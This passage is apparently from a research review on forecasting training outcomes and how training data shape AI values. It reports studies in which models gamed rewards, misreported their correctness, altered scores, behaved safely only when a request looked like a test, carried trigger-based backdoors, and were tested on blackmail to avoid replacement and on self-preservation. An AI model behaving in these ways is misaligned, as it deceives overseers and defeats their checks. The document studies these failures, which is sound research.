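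*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far, without choosing a formula in advance. The network learned from publicly available models saved at successive points in their training. Besides past accuracy, it receives each model's losses on individual tokens, which an average would hide. On 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped law, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen before. A low mean error can still hide large errors on a few tasks. Because the method needs accuracy measurements from the run itself, it cannot forecast a run that has not started.

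Another approach is to predict the loss first, then use it to predict task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, settings and architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This condition is strict, because developers often change the data between a small model and its successor. The link between loss and capability may also be weaker than this finding suggests, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tasks. It adds that earlier scaling-law methods have not been tested on demanding reasoning problems such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

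Training after pretraining further weakens the link between pretraining compute and performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on people's preferences can greatly change a model's performance without changing its pretraining compute. It also cites work showing that training on the test tasks, or similar ones, can make performance look more predictable. A regular curve across published models may therefore partly reflect developers preparing them all for the same tests. The paper says, however, that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments. Forecasts thus seem to work best for a developer who changes only the scale, and worst for an outsider comparing finished models.

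### Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

The early part of a training run can help predict its outcome. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) recorded 23,788 training runs of small image classifiers across three architectures and two datasets, varying the learning rate and three other settings. A statistical model used the settings and data from the first five epochs (passes through the training data) to predict the final accuracy of runs that were not used to fit it. It accounted for between 92 and 99 per cent of the variation, depending on the architecture and dataset, and its predictions were already useful after one epoch.

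Naik and colleagues also measured how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction and how fast the weights grew. Adding these measurements to the loss and accuracy curves improved the predictions in every case, though sometimes negligibly.

The figures are less impressive than they look, mostly for reasons given in the paper. Every run lasted only 15 epochs, so five epochs are a third of the run. The researchers deliberately included many runs near the border between success and failure, so the error rates do not describe an ordinary developer's experiments. Explaining a high share of the variation is also easier when outcomes differ widely. If final accuracies typically differ from their mean by 20 percentage points, explaining 95 per cent of the variation still leaves a typical error of about 4.5 points. That is accurate enough to identify a run that will fail, but not to choose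 between two good ones. The statistical model also needed thousands of completed runs to learn from, which nobody could afford to produce with a large language model. Predictors trained on one dataset misjudged absolute accuracy on the other, although they still ranked the runs fairly well.

Forecasting the weights themselves is much harder. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, studied small image networks and three language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. For the language models, they used copies saved 1,000 training steps apart and tested whether the last five changes in the weights helped predict the next five. Their methods ranged from assuming each weight would keep moving in the same direction to fitting a linear rule to the recent changes.

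Simple parameters, such as the constants that units add to their totals, changed in a fairly regular way. The large weight matrices, which do most of the computation, were largely unpredictable as a whole. They contained small groups of predictable weights, but these groups changed as training went on. At one stage in the smallest language model, the latest direction of movement in these matrices predicted their future direction less accurately than chance, so the weights were tending to reverse direction.

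Wang and colleagues present their measurements as a way to examine a run afterwards, not to skip part of it, and a more powerful predictor might find regularities that theirs missed. Still, the contrast with Naik and colleagues is what one would expect from learning mechanics: a run's final accuracy can be predictable long before anyone can predict how its weights will change next.

### Values are too fine a detail for these forecasts

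None of these methods can predict which values a model will have, because values barely affect the average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on whether a character in a text admits a mistake, and that a change in training lowers the model's probability for the honest continuation from 90 to 10 per cent. The loss on that token rises by about 2.2, which raises the average by 0.00002. In the scaling example, at 10,000 C₀, about 0.06 per cent more computing power would offset this increase. No forecast of loss is accurate enough to distinguish the two models, although one gives honesty a much lower probability.

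Developers could instead measure a disposition directly in small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as they do with task performance. They would face all the same difficulties, and a small model may also be unable to tell whether anyone is watching it. If so, its behaviour is no evidence of what a larger model will do when it can tell.

The curves for reinforcement learning have a similar limitation. A model disposed to solve problems correctly and one disposed to satisfy the checking program could follow the same curve to the same ceiling.

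## How much results differ when training is repeated

Two models can follow the same learning curve and still have different dispositions. To find out how often this happens, researchers repeat a training run, either changing only the seed or keeping the seed and slightly disturbing the weights. They then compare the weights, losses and behaviour of the finished networks. Without the seed, no one can predict what differs between seeds, however well they know the architecture and the data.

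Let B be a score for some behaviour. Without the seed, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of B over all seeds, and that error equals the variance,

E[(B − E[B])²] = Var(B).

If all runs score between 83 and 85, a forecast of 84 is never off by more than one point. If half the runs score 0 and the other half 100, the forecast with the smallest maximum error is 50, which no run will score. Knowing the random seed helps only if the forecaster can work out its effect, which for a practical network still means doing the training run.

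### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer for 93.1 per cent of these pairs. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only about 72 per cent.

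The copies differed much more on sentences written to test whether they relied on a crude rule, that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words. Under this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Results were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so copies do not always differ much on unfamiliar inputs.

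*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that training runs differed on stress tests, which cover conditions that ordinary test data do not. A training set-up is underspecified when it leaves open which of several equally good solutions a run will find.

### The effect of one changed weight

Changing the seed changes thousands or millions of starting weights at once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made much smaller changes. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both to the end on the same examples in the same order.

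To compare two finished networks θ₁ and θ₂, they measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂).

For example, in the chain of two weights with a target of 2, both solutions have a loss of 0. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so their product is 0 instead of 2 and the loss is 2. The barrier is therefore 2, although the two networks compute the same function.

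Two networks can have a barrier between them and still behave the same, so Kwok and colleagues also reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers. Networks with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal activity. Both results suggest that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still find more in common.

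In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier, even though the copies reached similar accuracy. The same disturbances had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were runs that raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, but none of these changes removed the early sensitivity.

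Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, which should make fine-tuning easier to predict than training from scratch. However, on two language tasks the model with the most pretraining was the least stable. BERT can also reach quite different solutions from the same pretrained weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained fall into two regions with a barrier between them. Copies in one region use syntax, while those in the other rely on shared words.

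In a textbook chaotic system, a small disturbance grows by a constant factor each step. If it starts at size d and doubles every 100 steps, it reaches size 1 after 100 × log₂(1/d) steps. For d = 10^-8 this takes about 2,660 steps, and halving d adds only 100 steps. To stay below 1 for 143,000 steps, the disturbance would have to start below about 10^-430, which is far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

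Kwok and colleagues found that in real training, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, so we cannot use a doubling time to estimate how long a forecast of the weights will stay accurate. But if changing one starting weight can change where a run ends, forecasting the final weights requires an almost exact record of the starting ones.

### Fifty small language models

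*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different seeds, including the original run. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches.

Among models of the same size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were exceptions. Both were models with 410 million parameters whose loss had jumped suddenly during training.

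Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. At the end of training κ was about 0.5. If there are four possible answers and chance agreement is 25 per cent, this means that two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. A forecaster could therefore know quite accurately how many questions a model will get right without knowing which ones.

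Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, and then fell. This may be because language models at that stage rely mostly on word frequencies, which are nearly the same for every seed.

The study also measured gender stereotypes, which are closer to what a developer would call a disposition than test accuracy is. Scores varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable tests, not to real differences between the models. The study therefore doesn't establish how consistent such dispositions are when training is repeated.

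### Skills that only some runs acquire

A stable average can hide large differences between runs in a single skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly failed.

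The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump if, by chance, one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded. Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters. They made 80 versions of the model, each with new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some versions scored near 0 because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others did at least as well as guessing. All versions learned the format when the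 share was above 20 per cent. With a model three times larger, all versions learned it at 10 per cent. The distribution of training loss across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, so even a scaling law that predicted this loss perfectly could not be used to predict whether a particular run had learned to answer exam questions.

Another of their experiments trained models to turn English statements into questions, using example questions that all fitted two rules. For "the dog that can bark will sleep", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "will the dog that can bark sleep?" A rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary and produces "can the dog that bark will sleep?" The other sentences in the training data could favour either rule. In a set of runs where 90 per cent of these sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models followed it on every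 test question, but some followed the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models were less consistent from question to question and typically scored about 70 per cent.

In this small-scale test, the six-layer runs learned different rules. If inductive bias alone determined what a network learns from ambiguous data, they would all have learned the same one. The bias and the data together seem to have set the probability of each rule, and the seed determined which one each run learned.

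*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied when skills appear, using the models from *PolyPythias*. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten runs at each of the two largest model sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the right answer rose abruptly, at a point in training that depended on the seed.

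The attention heads changed which earlier parts of the text they drew on at the same time as the jump. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump and imposing them on the version saved just before it. This helps explain what changes when a skill appears, but does not let us predict when it will appear in a run with a given seed.

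Larger models acquired the skills earlier and more reliably. Chance may therefore matter less for any given skill as models grow, though harder skills could still depend on the random seed in large models.

### Why a fixed seed may not be enough

Rounding can change the result of a training run even when the seed is fixed to make the run repeatable. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still change the total.

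This affects finished models as well as training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation in the output of served language models to the number of requests that a server processes together. That number changes with the server's load and affects how the processors divide up long sums. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system, though the server would repeat the answer if exactly the same set of requests arrived.

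The company asked a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, with the software always choosing the most probable next token. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

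Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds for 1,000 requests. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving system, adopted the approach.

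The fix does not guarantee the same results on different hardware or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) tests how hardware, software and numerical precision affect where a model's outputs diverge. It proposes storing each weight in 16 bits but doing all calculations in 32, which reduces rounding errors without doubling the memory needed for the weights.

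Rounding can also vary between training runs. One common method for calculating the gradients of attention adds numbers in an order that depends on which processor core finishes first, and the order can change how the sum is rounded. Since changing a single weight can alter the outcome of a run, rounding differences early in training might do so too, although Kwok and colleagues did not test this directly.

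Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's answers and another to train the model on them. The two programs may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's runs, the reward collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a standard correction, or when both programs produced exactly the same probabilities. A complete training specification therefore has to include hardware and software details that developers seldom consider part of the training.

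### What separately trained networks have in common

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that seven image generators make nearly the same picture from the same noise, even when their designs and training methods differ. Such generators are trained on noisy pictures throughout, so the data probably constrain their responses more tightly than BERT's training data constrained its responses to misleading sentences.

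Simon and colleagues list shared representations as one of the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a model. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, the representations in increasingly capable models converge on a common statistical model of reality. They reported this convergence even between image models and text models.

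*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this gives 768 chances to find a high score.

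To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above the level that this produced by chance. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between a widely used measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the measure no longer rose systematically with model size.

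The correction had much less effect on a measure based on neighbours, whose correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. For each of 1,024 items, this measure finds the ten others with the most similar representations in each model and calculates the fraction that the two models share. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

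*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that this agreement is only local. The study linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections and compared which pairs were joined. These connections were also more alike among more capable models. But the more closely distances were required to match, the weaker the agreement and its link with ability became. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the original hypothesis, in its idealised form, implies that distances should match as well. The current evidence therefore supports a shared pattern of relations between things, but gives little support to a shared geometry.

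Networks with similar internal representations can still behave differently. In *PolyPythias*, models trained from different seeds represented linguistic information similarly but often gave different answers. Likewise, an honest model and a deceptive one might both represent lying as similar to fraud.

### Which quantities repeat

Average performance varies least when training is repeated, and some of the variation in test scores arises only because test sets are finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar sentences. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, because its fine-tuning was unstable. Even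 average performance is therefore predictable only for training methods that work reliably.

Repeated runs give some of the same individual answers, and more of them when the runs start from the same pretrained model. The final weights differ unless the whole calculation is identical. Of the quantities described so far, the coarser ones are more repeatable, but the rules that networks learn do not follow this pattern. A rule for forming questions is a very coarse property, which can be stated in one sentence, yet it changed completely from one seed to another. The repeatability of such a rule seems to depend on how strongly the training data favour it over the alternatives.

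Values may follow the same pattern, since they also concern situations that training did not cover. None of these experiments measured a model's values reliably, so they neither confirm nor refute the suggestion by Yudkowsky and Soares that a powerful AI trained twice might have different values each time. They show that one well-behaved run is weak evidence about the next. If a bad disposition arises in a tenth of runs, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten runs will all be free of it, and a developer would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Zhao and colleagues call training large models from many seeds prohibitively expensive, so researchers have to estimate such probabilities mostly from small models.

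## Experiments that trace values to training data

Researchers study how data shape a model's values by fine-tuning copies of one model on different small datasets and comparing how the copies behave in situations none of the datasets covers. The results of several experiments surprised the researchers. Other experiments, mostly from 2026, test whether a person, a language model or a formula can predict such results before training starts.

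### Rewards that fit more than one goal

A system may learn a goal that scores perfectly in training but differs from the intended one, and then pursue it competently when conditions change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes examples from a 2026 study in which researchers built four environments with deliberate loopholes and used reinforcement learning to train language models in them.

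In one environment, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to respond to the style instead of the content, so they behaved safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use. In another, the models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct. When these reports were rarely audited, the models claimed to be right even when they were wrong. Models that had to submit a program in a file with a score field learned to alter the score instead of solving the task.

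Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted the false reports. Suppose that claiming to be right scores one point, or minus four if an audit shows the claim is false. If audits cover a share q of the claims, a false claim scores 1 − 5q points on average. When q is below 20 per cent, this is more than the zero points for an honest admission.

It is harder to predict what such a model will do elsewhere. Models that had learned one exploit were generally better at others or found them sooner, and student models cheated more after training on the outputs of a cheating teacher. This partly fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever a model was doing when the reward arrived. But the habit carried over to tasks with different loopholes, so it was less tied to its original context than shard theory might suggest. The models often also improved at the intended task, which made the cheating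 harder to notice from their scores.

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, and its effects may extend beyond cheating. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning, can change behaviour far outside the training tasks.

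### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known surprise of this kind is emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, lists some of the behaviour that small changes to training data have produced. Models suggested stealing cargo from ships, put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a dinner party and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill the infant Einstein.

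In controls run by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code in an educational setting. The effect therefore depended on both the flawed code and what the conversation implied about why the assistant was writing it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a further variant, in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It also behaved badly in general only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

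Other narrow datasets have had stranger effects. According to Ye and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. This makes sense in hindsight, because a person who used those names probably lived then. But the data are also consistent with a modern assistant that uses old bird names, which is probably what most people would have predicted.

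Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates data that never mention the trait and may consist only of number sequences. A student model trained on these data can acquire the trait, even though nothing in their content explains it.

A short calculation shows how this is possible when the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters to θ₀ + Δ, and that the linear approximation from the theory of wide networks holds. The teacher's output on an input x then differs from the student's by ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error on that input, its parameters change by

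r (∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ) ∇f(x; θ₀).

The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to (∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ)², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. The student may still not acquire a particular trait, since it might copy other differences first. The result also shows why reading the numbers may be useless for prediction: their effect on the student depends on the parameters that the two models share, which someone with only the data can't see.

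### Explanations of emergent misalignment

The persona selection hypothesis explains emergent misalignment as a change in which character the model simulates. Researchers have looked for signs of this inside networks. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the persona vectors of Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), which come from running a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind. Subtracting the average internal activity in one condition from that in the other gives a direction,

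v = average activity (evil) − average activity (kind).

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such directions. A developer can also check how strongly a dataset's examples point along v before training on them. Ye and colleagues list this check among the methods for screening data.

Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, and reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. To test this, they fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then gave the models 822 prompts from real users, chosen because each allowed a harmful answer, and had another language model rate how evil each reply was.

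They measured how closely each test prompt resembled the training prompts, using the original model from before the harmful fine-tuning. The distance is 1 − cos(h, c), where h is the model's internal activity at the end of a test prompt, c is the average activity over the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The replies became less evil as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order. For the models without harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

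The pattern is real, but several choices make it look stronger than it would be for a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They reported the network layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful reply.

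More importantly, the distance predicts where a model will misbehave but not whether it will. The study used only datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment. The same calculation on a dataset of cooking advice would give the shortest distances for prompts about food, but it would not show that a model trained on it stays harmless.

The study's other experiments show that misalignment also depends on the details of the data. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as short programs that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure programs as conversations. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the conversation versions. The internal directions for misalignment also differed between datasets. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the medical and insecure-code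 directions was close to zero, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

These results are evidence against a single switch for evil that every harmful dataset turns on, but they weaken the persona hypothesis less than Li and colleagues suggest. Li and colleagues point out that a model instructed to act evil does so however little the prompt resembles the training data, whereas a fine-tuned model does not. But fine-tuning might make a malicious character more likely mainly in conversations that resemble the training data, and different malicious characters might have different internal directions. A version of the hypothesis that allows for both possibilities is consistent with the results, although it would not have predicted them.

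Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during training to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effect. They found no clear case of a model that did as well on the training task and was better aligned elsewhere, so the broad effect in their experiments did not depend on one particular learning-rate schedule.

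### Changing the instruction instead of the answers

A method called inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from bad examples without changing the examples' answers. Hunter and colleagues describe it, citing 2025 studies by Tan and colleagues and by Wichers and colleagues. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to write insecure code. The model trains on the same insecure code, but it shows less misalignment when the instruction is absent.

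In the earlier case of the two programmers, seven examples of sabotage outweighed initial odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the conscientious one. But if the prompt asks for insecure code, a conscientious programmer might also supply it. Suppose the malicious programmer is now only 1.1 times as likely as the conscientious one to write each example, instead of three times. After seven examples, the odds are still more than 500 to 1 in favour of the conscientious programmer.

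The paper that introduced the method gives a different reason: requesting the behaviour makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. The learning rule supports this too. When a model is trained to produce a token it gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 1 to 90 per cent, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

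Both explanations predict the observed improvement, so that result alone can't show which is right. A developer might not need to know, because the method would work either way. But the explanations could give different predictions in a new case, such as an instruction that makes the bad answer highly probable while implying that the assistant is malicious. The persona account implies that the model could still learn malice when trained with that instruction, whereas the other account implies that the instruction should prevent this.

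### How training one trait changes others

In most of these studies, researchers picked datasets because something odd had happened. Hunter and colleagues were more systematic. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, narcissism and power-seeking, and strengthened one at a time in up to four ways: instructing the model to show the trait, putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a score for the trait as the reward. After each change they measured all the other traits. They used three models, each with 9 or 120 billion parameters.

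The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one, and some of the changes were unwelcome. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation.

The researchers then compared several ways to predict these side effects. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and observed effects of fine-tuning.

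| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Requires other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Yes |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 | Yes |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 | No |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5, at best | 0.35 | No |
| Fine-tuning on data that target no trait | 0.34 | Yes |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | No |
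| Forecast by the model itself | 0.24 | No |
| Effect of training in the opposite direction, from the other trait to this one | 0.18 | Yes |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in rank that a prediction accounts for, which is about half for fine-tuning other models and an eighth for Claude's best forecasts. The instruction is probably the most useful predictor for a developer, because it takes very little compute and needs no training. It did not work as well for other training methods, since reinforcement learning on a trait produced rather different side effects from fine-tuning on the same trait.

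The persona hypothesis does not easily explain this difference, because the method of selection should matter little if training simply selected a more cooperative character. However, the traits formed the same three groups in all three models. The first contained narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. The second had care for the user at one end and spite and punitiveness at the other. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is partly right but leaves a great deal unexplained.

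Training a model for cooperation increases its compliance with harmful requests. In hindsight the reason seems obvious, because complying is a way of cooperating with whoever is asking. But the forecast based on human personality was that a more cooperative model would comply less and care more about the user. That reasoning is also plausible, so hindsight can make the result seem more predictable than it was.

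### Training on documents about AI

To instil values, developers can train a model on documents about how AI systems behave, as well as on examples of good replies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

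This experiment is close to the test that would distinguish character selection from a bias that depends only on the architecture and learning rule. Models that shared both behaved differently after pretraining on different text. The experiment does not show how broadly such an effect generalises, because questions about AI systems in difficult situations resemble the documents that the models had read.

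OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, examined this with a model about the size of its o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that chose an aligned action, such as reporting a security flaw. A second copy trained on as many documents about AI systems that chose a misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

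On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety, which were slightly less similar to the documents. In realistic conversations, the two copies trained on extra documents usually scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without them. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI on one benchmark of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

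Predictions based on what the documents recommended would therefore have been right for the questions closest to the documents and mostly wrong for the rest. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment may have made the subject more salient to the models, whichever action the AI in the story chose. The result does not refute *Alignment Pretraining*, because OpenAI added the documents later in training and used a different model with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI also did not test documents that state a model's intended values, such as the constitutions some developers use, but it lists training on knowledge of a model's written specification as an option for future work.

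### Forecasts made before training

The studies above tested predictions about particular traits or datasets. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a larger test with more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The task in each question is to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make it worse in a given way. A change counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

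To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. In one question, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments and asks whether this is wise. Only one of the four replies flatters the user, and the score is how often the model picks the flattering reply. Forecasters could learn from the results of weaker models, but the final test used the five most capable models, with datasets that had not appeared before.

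The main score is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Seventeen leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers simply described the case and asked for a forecast. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, though they were weaker models than the other forecasters.

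A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80. In this system, a language model investigates the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns in it. A second step scores how consistently the data push towards the failure in question, and how strongly they push towards their worst failure of any kind. The forecaster combines these two scores with two background facts: how often that failure emerged in other training runs, and how often the model already showed it. The formula is

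p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant, and the researchers fitted the weights to the weaker models' results. Almost all the weight went to the strength of the worst failure. The forecaster thus relied mainly on how bad the data were overall, much less on which particular failure they resembled.

The forecaster's usefulness depends on how often failures occur, which was in about 22 per cent of the test cases. On a version of the test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, then in 1,000 cases with the 22 per cent failure rate it would catch 154 of the 220 failures and raise 234 false alarms. About 40 per cent of its warnings would be correct, which could justify a closer look at a dataset but not much more.

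The purpose-built system's probabilities were also more accurate than a simple baseline. They were scored by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so lower is better. The system scored 0.134, while forecasting the overall rate of 22 per cent every time would score 0.172. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them itself, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula but scored 0.206, worse than the baseline.

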